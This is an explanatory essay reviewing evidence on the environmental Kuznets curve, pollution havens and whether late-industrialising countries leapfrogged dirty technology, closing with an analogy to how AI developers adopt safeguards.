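The early regressions are also suspect because income and emissions both drift over time, with each year's figure starting from the last. Two series that drift this way often look related even when they aren't. To test how serious this problem was, Tom Verbeke and Marc De Clercq randomly generated large numbers of artificial drifting series. Stern reports that they found an upside-down U between them in 40% of cases.

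Statisticians can test whether two drifting series move together in the long run. Roger Perman and Stern did this for sulphur emissions and income in 74 countries between 1960 and 1990. Only about half of the countries passed the standard test individually, and in many of those pollution fell first and rose later as income grew, the opposite of the predicted curve.

Anjum, Burke and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling the Emissions-Income Relationship Using Long-Run Growth Rates*, avoid much of this problem by comparing growth rates instead of levels. For each country, they take the average yearly growth of emissions per person over several decades and ask how it depends on the average growth of income, on how rich the country was, and on how much it polluted to begin with. Stern's 2015 review combines their results with those of two similar studies:

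| Pollutant | Effect of 1% income growth at average income | Turning point (2005 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +0.89% | $2.6 million |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions | +0.85% | $101,000 |
| Greenhouse gases from farming, forestry and land use | +0.45% | None |
| Fine particles in the air | +0.01% | $7,018 |

The turning points for carbon and sulphur are so high and uncertain that there is effectively no turning point, and growth adds to these emissions at every income countries actually have. Fine particles do fit the curve, but loosely. The standard error of their turning point is about $5,400, and even in a country four times as rich as the average, 1% growth lowers the concentration by less than 0.1%.

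Sulphur emissions have fallen a long way in rich countries. Stern argues that this can happen even if growth raises emissions, because emissions also tend to fall over time for reasons unrelated to a country's own growth, by about 1% a year for sulphur. In a country of average income, economic growth of 1% per person a year nearly cancels this decline, so sulphur emissions fall by only about 0.1% a year. With growth of 6%, they rise by about 4% a year.

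The fastest-growing economies of recent decades were middle-income countries such as China, while rich countries mostly grew slowly. These middle-income countries polluted more because they were growing fast, and they would have done so at any income. The difference in growth rates makes a graph of pollution against income look like an upside-down U.

### Newer estimates and China's emissions

Economists' estimates of the curve still depend on their methods. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, a meta-analysis of 588 earlier results, found that the data, the statistical technique and the pollutant all influenced whether a study detected a curve and where it put the turning point. The combined evidence did not support a curve for greenhouse gases.

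A more recent study, *Environmental Kuznets curve and green regulation* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025), gives the hypothesis more support. It used data from about 190 countries between 1989 and 2022 and found that carbon dioxide emissions start to fall at an income of about $25,000, roughly a hundredth of the figure in Stern's review. The different periods studied may explain some of the gap, since the review's carbon data run from 1971 to 2010 and many rich countries have cut their emissions since then. The study also found that stricter climate policy makes the curve lower and flatter. If so, a country's laws affect how much it pollutes at a given income, and the $25,000 figure is an average over countries with very different laws.

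China is the most important case. Anjum and colleagues note that its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output fell faster between 1971 and 2010 than those of most developed countries. Its total emissions still rose sharply because its economy grew so quickly.

China's carbon dioxide emissions have recently been falling. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, estimates that they fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Coal use dropped, and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, continued to reduce demand for oil. Like Covid, an oil shock lowers emissions without making anyone richer, so one such quarter is weak evidence of a turning point. If the decline lasts, though, it will count against the idea that emissions start to fall at a fixed level of income. America's carbon emissions kept growing until the recession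 of 2008, when the average American was much richer than the average person in China is now.

### What made pollution fall

Grossman and Krueger divided changes in pollution into three effects, and economists still use this division. The scale effect is the extra pollution from producing more. The composition effect is the change in pollution when a country changes what it produces. The technique effect is the change when industries pollute more or less per unit of output.

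Suppose a country produces $100 million of output a year, half of it steel and half services. Steelmaking emits 10 tonnes of a pollutant per million dollars of output and services emit 1 tonne, so the country emits 550 tonnes a year.

| Change | Emissions afterwards | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output doubles | 1,100 tonnes | Scale: +550 |
| Steel's share falls from 50% to 40% | 920 tonnes | Composition: −180 |
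| Steelworks halve their emissions per dollar | 520 tonnes | Technique: −400 |

The country ends up twice as rich and slightly cleaner, and it owes most of the improvement to its steelworks.

Real economies look much like this. Arik Levinson attributed nearly 80% of the clean-up of American manufacturing between 1987 and 2001 to the technique effect. According to Cherniwchan and Taylor, researchers have found the same pattern in Europe, Canada and China. In West Germany and the Netherlands, output grew by more than a quarter during the 1980s. Changes in what they produced lowered sulphur emissions by 4.5% in West Germany and raised them by 5.7% in the Netherlands. Saving energy, switching fuels and cleaning up exhaust gases reduced sulphur emissions by about 74% in both countries.

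So the common story that countries get cleaner by swapping factories for offices explains rather little. They get cleaner mainly because the factories do.

An industry's emissions per unit of output fall when its factories adopt better technology, and also when clean firms grow and dirty firms shrink or close. The technique effect includes both. Scott Holladay and Lawrence LaPlue found that in American manufacturing, such shifts between firms accounted for more than 40% of the fall in emissions per unit of output for some pollutants.

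The reason firms changed is less clear. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker attribute the technique effect in American manufacturing almost entirely to environmental regulation. Cherniwchan and Taylor agree that regulation matters and that richer voters tend to demand more of it. But they doubt that rising incomes can explain the whole fall, because emissions per unit of output have fallen a lot even for pollutants that governments regulate lightly or not at all.

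Leaded petrol shows how technology and income can together reduce pollution. Hilton and Levinson found no sign of a curve in the data from before 1983. By 1992 there was some evidence of one, because rich countries had taken most of the lead out of their petrol. Being rich had not helped much until there was a practical way to do without lead. Rich countries were then generally the first to use it, although many poorer ones also had low-lead petrol by 1992.

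### Can pollution fall without a growing effort?

In the planner's economy, safety improves because people spend a growing share of their income on it. Many theories of the Kuznets curve explain falling pollution in the same way, but they are hard to reconcile with figures on what countries actually spend.

One line of theory compares γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, with σ, which measures how easily producers can replace pollution with other inputs, such as labour or filters. Once a society has begun to clean up, further growth raises pollution if γ is less than 1/σ and lowers it if γ is greater. If σ is 0.5, for instance, γ has to be above 2 for growth to lower pollution. If both numbers stay fixed, pollution moves in only one direction, so a curve requires one of them to change as the country grows. These theories usually also assume that polluters pay for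 all the harm they do, which Stern finds implausible.

In *The Green Solow model*, Brock and Taylor (2010) derive the curve without any of this. They start from Robert Solow's standard model of economic growth, in which a poor country grows quickly while it builds its first factories and roads, then slows down because each further investment adds less. They add pollution, and assume that the country always spends the same share of output on reducing it and that the technology for doing so improves at a steady rate.

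Suppose that better technology lowers emissions per unit of output by 4% a year. While the economy grows by 8% a year, emissions rise by about 4% a year. They stop rising when growth slows to 4%, and fall by about 1% a year once it settles at 3%. The result is a Kuznets curve, even though the country never increases its effort to cut pollution. If growth settles above 4%, emissions keep rising.

The history of American pollution fits this model better than the idea that a country suddenly becomes rich enough to care. Emissions per dollar of output were already falling in 1948, about 25 years before total emissions of sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds peaked, and they kept falling at a fairly steady rate. If the United States had ignored pollution until it passed its main federal laws in the early 1970s, emissions per dollar should have stayed level until then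 and dropped sharply afterwards. However, Brock and Taylor mention that cities such as Pittsburgh and Los Angeles were fighting pollution long before the federal government was, so there was some regulation during the early decline too.

The spending figures fit less well with the idea that clean air is a luxury, because a luxury should take up a growing share of income. American spending on pollution control rose quickly as a share of output until 1975, then stayed roughly level until the figures end in 1995. In European countries it averaged between 1% and 2% of output. Meanwhile, American sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 32 million tons in 1973 to 17 million in 2001. One possible explanation is that pollution control became cheaper, so the same share of income bought much cleaner air. The official figures also leave out some of the cost of regulation, so the true share may have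 followed a different trend.

The Green Solow model can also explain why economists have had trouble finding a single turning point. If two countries have the same saving rate and the same technology for reducing pollution, but workers in one are more productive from the start, their emissions can peak after the same number of years. The more productive country will be richer when that happens. A country that saves more will grow fast for longer and reach its peak later. In this model, then, countries don't share the single turning point that economists have tried to estimate with regressions.

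The model does not explain why a country would always spend the same share on pollution control. The model also requires poor countries to grow faster than rich ones, and Stern adds that they generally have not. Depending on the version, it accounts for 14% to 42% of the differences in how fast countries' carbon emissions grew. Cherniwchan and Taylor, one of whom helped invent the model, complain that "technological progress" is a vague explanation that is hard to prove wrong.

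The model also implicitly assumes that governments keep tightening pollution policy. It holds constant the share that firms spend on pollution control, but firms do not spend money on this for its own sake. For them to keep spending the same share as the technology improves, the price they pay for polluting has to rise steadily, whether through a tax or through rules that have the same effect.

### Did rich countries move their pollution abroad?

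A less flattering explanation for falling pollution in rich countries is that they closed their dirty factories and bought the same goods from poorer countries. Economists distinguish two claims. The pollution haven effect is that stricter rules in one country push some polluting production elsewhere. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade makes dirty industries move to countries with weak rules.

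If rich countries had cleaned up by sending their dirty factories abroad, the last countries to industrialise could not do the same, because they would have nowhere left to send theirs.

Grossman and Krueger looked for the effect in trade between the United States and Mexico and did not find it. They were not surprised, because pollution control cost American manufacturers only about 1.4% of the value they added. That is small compared with the differences in wages and other costs that normally determine where factories are built.

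Later researchers with better methods did find the effect. Rema Hanna found that American multinationals increased their foreign output by 9% in response to stricter air-quality rules on their domestic factories. In Canada, similar rules cut exports by 32% among the most affected plants that kept exporting. The clearest case is lead battery recycling. After the United States tightened its standard for lead in the air in 2009, the air near American recycling plants improved and exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Babies born near the Mexican plants then had lower birth weights.

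Cherniwchan and Taylor conclude that the effect is real but that nobody knows how large it is overall. It is unlikely to explain much of the clean-up in rich countries. If it did, steel and chemicals would have lost ground to cleaner industries and the composition effect would be large, but studies repeatedly find that it is small. The studies Stern reviews also find that moving production abroad played little or no role.

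Trade figures can make the movement of dirty industries to poorer countries look more important than it was. A rich country's imports may cause more pollution than its exports simply because poorer countries make the same goods with dirtier methods, so the difference does not show that the rich country got rid of its own dirty industries.

### What to expect from growth alone

Economic growth by itself raises most emissions. They fall when cleaner techniques spread faster than output grows, so those techniques have to spread faster in a fast-growing country. By Stern's estimates for sulphur, a country of average income that grows by 6% a year would need its techniques to improve about five times as fast as usual just to keep emissions level.

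Growth can still help indirectly. Richer countries tend to regulate more strictly and are often the first to adopt new ways of reducing pollution. But a government has to pass the rules, and someone has to invent the equipment. Higher incomes don't guarantee that either will happen, and both can happen before incomes rise.

The benefits also depend on who the pollution harms. People who breathe city smoke live under the government that can stop it, and smoke is one of the pollutants that come closest to following the curve. Carbon dioxide harms people all over the world, so each country has less reason to pay for reducing it. Between 1971 and 2010, growth raised carbon emissions in rich and poor countries alike. The record gives little reason to expect a country to deal with harms that fall mostly on foreigners just because it can afford to.

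When a country reduces one pollutant, another may also take its place as the main problem. Stern notes that in rich countries the main concern in air pollution has moved from soot to sulphur and nitrogen oxides, and then to carbon dioxide. Any one pollutant can therefore fall sharply while the total burden of pollution falls much less.

Even if the curve is correct, global pollution may not fall soon. Some early studies estimated that pollution peaks near the world's average income, and the World Bank concluded that growth would soon start reducing it. But a small number of rich people pull the average up, and most of the world's population was well below it. Selden and Song assumed the curve was correct and still projected that global emissions would rise for a long time.

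In 1995 Kenneth Arrow and several other economists and ecologists raised a more basic objection to growing first and cleaning up later. They argued that this works only if the damage along the way is reversible and not serious enough to stop the growth meant to pay for the clean-up.

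## Did countries that industrialised late skip the dirty technology?

Countries that industrialise today can buy cleaner technology that others have already invented, tested and made cheap, which Britain and the United States could not do when they industrialised. If today's industrialising countries adopt it early, their pollution may never rise as high as it did in the countries that industrialised first, and they may not have to grow rich before they clean up.

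To economists, leapfrogging means adopting a newer, cleaner technology without first using the older one. The Brazilian scientist José Goldemberg applied the idea to energy in an influential 1998 paper. *Assessing Energy Technology Leapfrogs* (Thurber, 2024) gives the example of a light bulb so efficient that a home solar panel can power it, so the household doesn't need a grid connection. The best-known success is the mobile phone, which spread through sub-Saharan Africa between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s and saved telephone companies the expense of laying many more landlines.

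A country can skip the older version of one technology without its whole economy being any cleaner than rich economies were at the same income. A modern refrigerator uses less electricity than an old one, but a family that buys its first refrigerator still uses more electricity than it did before. If better technology also lets many more people afford refrigerators, the country's electricity use may rise just as fast as it did elsewhere.

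### Energy use at the same income

In *Energy Leapfrogging*, the economist Arthur van Benthem tested whether whole economies had leapfrogged. He had previously worked on long-term energy scenarios at Shell. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *Leapfrog or Backfire?*, he recalls that his Shell team assumed efficient technology would make China's energy use grow more slowly than rich countries' had when they were developing.

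Van Benthem collected figures on energy use, energy prices and income for 76 countries and eight sectors. He compared how much energy use grew with each 1% rise in income in today's poorer countries and in rich countries when they were equally poor. He also compared the two groups' energy use per person, but gave that less weight because climate, geography and politics differ so much between countries.

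The two groups overlap at incomes between $3,500 and $10,000 per person. If leapfrogging were widespread, the income elasticity of energy use in that range should be lower for today's poorer countries. Van Benthem estimated this elasticity in five ways, which differ in how they account for changes over time, such as worldwide technical progress.

| Allowance for changes over time | Poorer countries today | Rich countries in the past | p-value of the difference |
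| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same for all countries | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.066 |
| Separate for each group | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.104 |
| Separate for each income band | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.439 |
| Separate for each group and band | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.706 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.641 |

(The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least this large if the two elasticities were really the same.)

None of the five estimates shows leapfrogging. In the first row, doubling income raises energy use by about 59% in today's poorer countries and by only 18% in the rich countries of the past. But the figure for rich countries is very imprecise, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself, and in the last three rows the gap could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against large-scale leapfrogging than for the idea that late industrialisers do worse. Van Benthem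 also found no difference in energy use per person.

He thinks other trends probably cancelled out the savings from better technology. One is that people at a given income now buy more things that use energy. His example is the Suzuki Maruti Alto, which sold in India for about $3,500 and travelled 40 miles on a gallon of petrol. It is far more efficient than the cars Americans drove a century ago, but it is also cheap enough for many more people to own one. Air conditioners and screens have spread in a similar way.

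The other trend is that poorer countries now make many of the industrial goods that richer countries use. China burns coal to make steel for export, and that energy counts towards China's consumption. But van Benthem repeated his analysis for separate sectors and found that outsourcing could not fully explain the missing savings. He also found suggestive evidence that changes in what people buy had played a part.

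*Energy Leapfrogging or Not* (2015), an economist's comment on the study, notes that earlier work on energy and growth implies the same thing. That work found that the relationship between income and energy use had stayed almost constant over several decades, which would mean that a country reaching a given income now uses about as much energy as one that reached it earlier.

### Why newer data gave a different answer

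Brantley Liddle and Hillard Huntington ran a similar test with more data and found leapfrogging. Their working paper, *Leap-Frogging and Energy Consumption* (2019), covered up to 27 OECD members and 34 other countries from 1960 to 2016. They published the study as *There's technology improvement, but is there economy-wide energy leapfrogging?* (2021).

By their rough calculation, leapfrogging had cut the growth of energy use outside the OECD by about 35%. At 5% annual growth, for example, energy use doubles in about 14 years. Slowing that growth by 35% saves a substantial amount of energy, but energy use still doubles in about 22 years.

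The findings differ largely because the studies use different years to represent the rich countries' past. Liddle and Huntington added observations of OECD countries from the 1960s and 1970s, and of poorer countries from 2007 to 2016. Liddle (2022), in *What Is the Temporal Path of the GDP Elasticity of Energy Consumption*, says van Benthem's data begin in 1978, but van Benthem gives 1960 as the first year in his own summary of his study.

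The starting year matters because of the oil crises. The price of oil roughly tripled between 1973 and 1974, then doubled by 1980. Rich countries responded with efficiency standards for vehicles and equipment, and power companies stopped burning heavy fuel oil. When the price fell by more than 70% between 1980 and 1986, energy use did not return to its earlier trend. Liddle estimates that the income elasticity of energy use in OECD countries was about 1 before the first crisis and has been about 0.6 since 1986.

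A middle-income country in 2010 therefore looks efficient compared with a rich country in the 1960s, but ordinary compared with one in the 1980s. Liddle thinks its elasticity is no lower than that of rich countries in the same years. On this account, late industrialisers skipped a wasteful period because they grew after the oil crises had changed the technology on sale everywhere, and they were about as efficient as their contemporaries.

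Liddle's account depends on the elasticity having been close to 1 before 1973, which other economists dispute. One study of 99 countries, which Liddle cites, found that the elasticity stayed at about 0.7 from 1971 to 2010. If it was also that low in the 1960s, most of the leapfrogging in Liddle's account did not happen.

Semieniuk (2026), in *Industrialization and Energy Demand*, is also sceptical. He examined 16 countries that had grown successfully at some point since the nineteenth century, among them the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and Vietnam. While they industrialised, their energy use almost always grew at least as fast as their output. The clearest exceptions are Ethiopia and Rwanda, which have only begun to industrialise. In the countries that industrialised earliest, energy use grew more slowly than output once they had largely finished industrialising. Semieniuk therefore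 argues that climate scenarios for Africa are implausible, because they combine very fast growth with hardly any extra energy use.

His result depends partly on leaving out firewood and other traditional fuels. The figures below show how many times larger output and energy use were at the end of each period than at the start.

| Country | Period | Output | Energy without traditional fuels | All energy |
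| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botswana | 1971–2018 | 26.1 | 46.2 | 15.1 |
| Malaysia | 1971–2018 | 15.4 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| India | 1980–2018 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Bangladesh | 2000–2018 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Vietnam | 2003–2018 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Energy use grew faster than output in all of these countries except India if traditional fuels such as wood are excluded, but only in Malaysia and Vietnam, and only slightly, if they are included. Semieniuk has good reason to exclude them, because counting wood would hide the growth in modern energy, most of which still comes from fossil fuels. A wood fire wastes most of its heat, so a family that switches to gas may use less energy in total and still cook much more.

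Semieniuk accepts that Liddle and Huntington have some evidence against his view. Their results may differ partly because he chose countries that grew fast, while they averaged over a much wider group. He also points to the rebound effect, in which people use machines more as the machines become more efficient. Recent estimates suggest that this cancels over half of the energy saved.

All of these studies measure energy use, which is an imperfect stand-in for pollution. Liddle points out that a country can replace coal with renewable power without using less energy. The studies suggest that late industrialisers will not use much less energy than their predecessors did, but whether they pollute less depends on which technologies they use. The histories of particular technologies are therefore more informative.

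### How poorer countries gave up leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The lead left through the exhaust and people breathed it in. It is particularly harmful to children, whose brains are still developing.

Rich countries began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because of concern about health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean other pollutants out of exhaust gas. Once American carmakers fitted converters to meet new air-quality rules, their cars needed unleaded petrol.

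The study by Hank Hilton and Arik Levinson, which found a pollution curve for lead only after 1983, covered 48 countries between 1972 and 1992. According to García Callejas (2006), in *The Automotive Lead Kuznets Curve*, its main innovation was to split lead pollution into two parts:

lead emissions = lead per gallon × gallons of petrol

Economic growth affects both how much petrol a country uses and how much lead is in each gallon. People drive more as they get richer, so they use more petrol, but a government can reduce the lead in each gallon at any level of national income. If a country's petrol use triples while the lead in each gallon falls by 90%, its lead emissions from petrol fall by 70%.

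The income at which lead emissions peaked was uncertain. One version of the regression put it at about $4,000 and another at $11,000. García Callejas criticises Hilton and Levinson for not checking whether income and lead seemed related only because both were changing over time, and for leaving out the number of cars. These are fair objections to the curve, but they matter less for explaining why lead fell. Hilton and Levinson attributed much of the decline to government action such as taxes and bans.

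Leaded petrol is also a better test than steel or chemicals, because the lead is emitted where people drive, so a rich country cannot move the pollution abroad. García Callejas objects that rich countries can still export their old, inefficient cars. That is true, but those cars do not have to run on leaded fuel.

Switching to unleaded petrol was fairly easy for drivers. Löfgren and Hammar (1999), in *The Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU*, report that it made no significant difference to the expected maintenance costs of cars without catalytic converters. A country could therefore change its fuel without first replacing its cars. The switch was harder for refineries, which had to find another way to prevent engine knock.

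Poorer countries mostly started removing lead from petrol later, but Hilton (2006), in *Poverty and pollution abatement*, found that they tended to remove it faster once they began. This is as you would expect if the countries that moved early had done the difficult work. By the 1990s, governments knew that unleaded petrol wouldn't ruin engines, and refiners already knew how to replace the lead.

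The last countries nevertheless took a long time to give up leaded petrol. More than 100 countries still used it in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped selling it by the beginning of 2006. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, over 40 years after rich countries had begun to phase it out.

Income does not explain that order. Algeria is richer than most of sub-Saharan Africa, but it refined its own petrol, while many of its poorer neighbours imported theirs and could simply order a different product. This is good evidence that poor countries can give up a pollutant long before they are rich. It also shows that the last countries to switch can take a long time when they have old equipment to protect.

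### Rules that come at lower incomes

Leaded petrol might be a special case, since banning it was cheap. But Susmita Dasgupta, Benoit Laplante and colleagues argued in *Confronting the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2002) that the curve was becoming lower and flatter more generally, with pollution beginning to fall at lower incomes than it had in the countries that industrialised first.

They gave several reasons. Richer countries regulate pollution more strictly, but most of the increase in strictness comes between low and middle incomes, so a country does not have to be rich to have serious rules. Governments can copy existing standards and monitor factories more cheaply than before. Multinational companies also face pressure from customers and investors at home, which can raise standards in the factories they own abroad. Even where the government is weak, people living near a factory sometimes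 negotiate with its owners.

This evidence shows that early regulation is possible. Even Stern, who doubts the curve, accepts that some developing countries have adopted rich countries' standards after a short delay. The evidence is a weaker guide to what other countries will do, because rules do little without inspectors and enforcement tends to improve with income. Researchers are also more likely to study cities that have cleaned up than cities that have not.

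China's car industry shows what can happen when pollution rules come late. In *Limits to Leapfrogging in Energy Technologies?* (2006), Kelly Sims Gallagher studied American carmakers' joint ventures with Chinese partners. These ventures were an ideal place for clean technology to spread by itself, because the American companies already owned modern pollution controls and fitted them to cars at home, and China had few cars, so there was little old equipment to replace.

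Gallagher found that American car companies supplied their Chinese joint ventures with outdated pollution controls. Better ones would have cost more, and Chinese law did not require them. A driver gains almost nothing from a catalytic converter, because the benefit of cleaner air is spread across everyone on the street. The joint ventures also passed on little of the knowledge Chinese engineers needed to develop better controls themselves.

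In 2000, China introduced national exhaust limits for cars, based on those Europe had adopted in 1992. It acted about eight years after Europe, but its people were much poorer than Europeans had been in 1992. A late industrialiser can therefore regulate later than the leaders but at a much lower income, though the delay matters more than the income to the people breathing the exhaust.

### Solar power and electric cars in 2025 and 2026

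Unlike catalytic converters, which only clean an engine's exhaust, solar panels produce something people want to buy, and they have become very cheap. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar power met 75% of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. Electricity generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2%, making 2025 only the fifth year this century in which it did not rise.

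China and India account for the worldwide fall in fossil generation. It dropped by 56 terawatt-hours in China and 52 in India, the first time this century that it had fallen in both countries in the same year. It rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in all other countries combined, so the worldwide drop was only 38. India's decline was also partly due to good conditions for hydropower and unusually slow growth in demand, so it may not continue every year.

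Neither country leapfrogged coal. They built two of the world's largest fleets of fossil-fuelled power stations and are now adding solar power on top. But they are cleaning up at a lower income than the United States did, which supports the idea that the curve has shifted.

Countries with few power stations are the better test. In *The Electric Fast Track*, Walter (2026) looked at the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of developing countries especially exposed to climate change. By his count, 46% of the forum has overtaken the United States in solar power use, and 51% in the share of energy demand met by electricity. He doesn't say whether these are percentages of countries, people or electricity demand.

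Solar's share can be high because a country uses little electricity. The average American uses about 12 megawatt-hours a year, far more than people in most of these countries, so a few solar farms can give a small country a higher solar share than the United States. More than half a billion people in the forum's countries have no electricity, and about as many have an unreliable supply. For them, the main question is whether solar power will let them use more energy without building the coal and gas plants that other countries built.

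Upfront cost has long been the main obstacle. Solar panels need no fuel, but the owner pays for nearly everything at the start, which is difficult for a government or household with little money. Walter calculates that solar power no longer needs more upfront investment than fossil power for the same yearly output. Buyers can also start small, because a solar system with batteries can cost a few thousand dollars, while a new gas plant with an import terminal costs billions.

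Walter's comparison leaves out fuel costs, which makes solar power look worse than it is, and borrowing costs, which makes it look better. Lenders charge more in countries they consider risky, and Walter estimates that this adds about $20 to the cost of each megawatt-hour of solar electricity in the forum's countries. Borrowing costs are one reason clean technology is still more expensive for poor countries, even when the panels cost the same everywhere.

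Electric cars have also begun to spread in some poor countries. Walter's examples are Nepal, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where he measures the share of car imports that are electric. That share can change faster than the mix of cars on the road, because cars take many years to wear out. Policy also matters. Ethiopia, for example, banned imports of petrol and diesel cars in 2024.

Walter works for Ember, an energy think tank that aims to speed up the move to clean energy, and his presentation was meant to persuade governments. That is a reason to look for other evidence, although much of his data comes from outside Ember, including the International Energy Agency and United Nations trade records. Chinese export records suggest that some countries, such as Pakistan, have imported much more solar capacity than their official statistics show. The gap overstates how much solar power is in use but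 unrecorded, because the two sets of figures measure capacity differently and some imported panels may still be in warehouses.

Thurber, a researcher at Stanford University, is sceptical of much of the talk about leapfrogging, but he agrees that large wind and solar farms are a success. In Kenya they make up more than 20% of generating capacity, a much higher share than rich countries had at a similar stage of development. He warns, however, that wind and solar farms need backup when the weather changes, and that batteries have worked well mainly in places such as California, which has plenty of conventional power stations.

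Thurber wrote this in 2024, and batteries have since become much cheaper. Ember reports that their cost fell by 20% in 2024 and a further 45% in 2025, a total fall of 56%. The world installed enough batteries in 2025 to move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. This weakens the cost objection to storage within a day. Supplying power through a week of cloud is harder, and the four hours of storage in Walter's comparison is not enough.

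Small home solar systems have a weaker claim to be a leapfrog. *Ignore the hype*, a commentary on solar homes in Kenya, points out that they provide nowhere near the service of a working grid. A mobile phone has at least one advantage over a landline, because it is portable. A small solar panel runs lights and a phone charger, which is a great improvement on kerosene, but a family that wants to cook or run a workshop will still want the grid or a much larger system. Cheaper panels and batteries are making larger systems more affordable, so this objection may also weaken.

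### When leapfrogging works

Thurber judges whether a country could leapfrog to a newer technology by whether rich countries have already proved it, whether it avoids expensive infrastructure, and whether it serves users at least as well as the old one. These tests suit phones and power stations, which people buy for themselves. The histories of petrol and cars suggest a fourth test, whether a law or an export market requires the cleaner version.

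| Case | As good or cheaper for the buyer? | Available ready-made? | Little old equipment in the way? | Required? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phones in Africa | Yes, better | Yes | Yes | No | Fast leapfrog |
| Unleaded petrol | About as good | Yes | Not where refineries were old | Yes | Worldwide, but slow to finish |
| Modern exhaust controls in China before 2000 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Carmakers supplied old ones |
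| Large solar and wind farms in Kenya | Yes, with backup | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Partial leapfrog |
| Home solar systems | Worse than a good grid | Yes | Yes | No | Partial |
| Hydrogen made with renewable power, as backup | Not yet known | No | Needs costly new pipes | Rarely | None so far |

Ready-made technology seems necessary, since every success in the table had it. A poor country gains little from a technology that rich countries are still trying to make work. Thurber gives hydrogen as an example and worries that governments will wait for it instead of building what already works.

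Ready-made technology is not enough, however. The American carmakers in China had the right equipment and no old factories to protect, but they had no reason to pay for it. A clean option can spread without a rule if it is cheaper or better for the buyer, as with phones and now often with solar power, but somebody has to require it when most of the benefit goes to other people. That requirement can come from a foreign government. A carmaker that wants to sell in Europe must meet European limits whatever the law is at home, although it can still make a dirtier version for its own market.

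Existing equipment can either delay a newer technology or help it work. Algeria's refineries delayed the end of leaded petrol, and a country that has just paid for a coal plant will want to run it for decades. But some technologies that leapfrog an older system also rely on it. Most early mobile calls in Africa went to landlines, and California's batteries work as well as they do partly because gas plants provide backup.

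A table of six cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Researchers also tend to choose cases whose outcome they already know, and a condition that looks decisive afterwards may have been hard to recognise at the time. The contrast between solar panels and exhaust controls is probably the most reliable part of the comparison, because it follows from who pays and who benefits. AI developers can already get some safeguards ready-made, but those that mainly protect strangers are more like catalytic converters, which mostly benefit people other than the buyer.

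## What in AI corresponds to income and to pollution?

The history of pollution is a useful guide to AI only if income and pollution both have counterparts in AI. Each has several possible counterparts, and different choices lead to different predictions.

### Three candidates for income

If income still means national income, we would expect developers in poorer countries to be less careful, mainly because their governments and courts require less of them, and to become more careful over decades as those countries grow richer. If income means a company's revenue, we would expect start-ups in any country to be less careful than large companies, but to add safeguards within a few years if their sales grow.

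Income could also mean the capability a developer has reached. Some frontier developers' safety policies tie safeguards to capability in this way. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk by a member of a nonprofit that designs tests for dangerous capabilities, describes using such tests to set thresholds that trigger stricter security. For example, a developer promises to guard a model's weights better if the model turns out to be able to help someone build a weapon. If income means capability, a latecomer should adopt each safeguard at the same level of capability as the leaders did.

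| "Income" means | Who should be more careful, Alibaba or Mistral? | When should a latecomer improve? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National income per person | Mistral, because France is richer than China | As its country grows richer |
| Company revenue | Alibaba, because it is far larger | As its sales grow |
| Capability reached | Whichever has the more capable model | When its model crosses a danger threshold |

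If capability is the counterpart of income, comparing the safeguards on two models released in the same month is misleading. A latecomer's newest model may have fewer safeguards than the newest frontier model but as many as the frontier developers used when their own models were that capable.

A latecomer may also need fewer safeguards. When DeepSeek matched o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, it let anyone download its model, which therefore had less protection against misuse. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out in 2025 that DeepSeek had reproduced general reasoning skills, which posed little specific risk. It would be more worrying if a latecomer let anyone download a model like Claude Opus 4, the first for which Anthropic could not rule out a certain level of bioweapons-related capability.

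Capability is the least like income of the three candidates. A developer that adds safeguards because its model has become dangerous is responding to the danger, and might do so whether it is rich or poor. This is somewhat reassuring about latecomers, since they eventually reach the same capability thresholds. However, the frontier developers' promises to add safeguards at those thresholds were voluntary, and a latecomer may not have made any.

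### Which AI harms are like smoke?

Some of the harm from AI falls on a developer's own users. A chatbot can give them bad medical advice, insult them or leak their private conversations. These harms resemble city smoke, and developers have even more reason to reduce them than cities had, because unhappy customers can switch to a competitor without waiting for an election. Since the curve fits smoke better than it fits most pollutants, these harms should start to fall while a developer is still fairly small. The prediction is weaker for harms that users don't notice, such as subtly biased advice.

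Other harms, such as fraud and faked images, fall on strangers in the same country. Harming them doesn't lose the developer customers, but they can vote, sue and complain to a regulator. The history of pollution suggests that the law will matter more than the developer's revenue. The law may not help much if the developer is abroad, because a regulator in Brazil has little power over a company in China or France that does no business in Brazil.

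Catastrophic misuse and loss of control are more like carbon dioxide, because the harm could reach anyone in the world. *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment* (Arrow, Bolin and colleagues, 1995) says that incentives to clean up pollution are likely to be weak wherever its costs fall on the poor, on future generations or on other countries. If catastrophic risks from AI follow the same pattern, they will not decline just because developers earn more. They may even rise, since a richer developer can train more powerful models.

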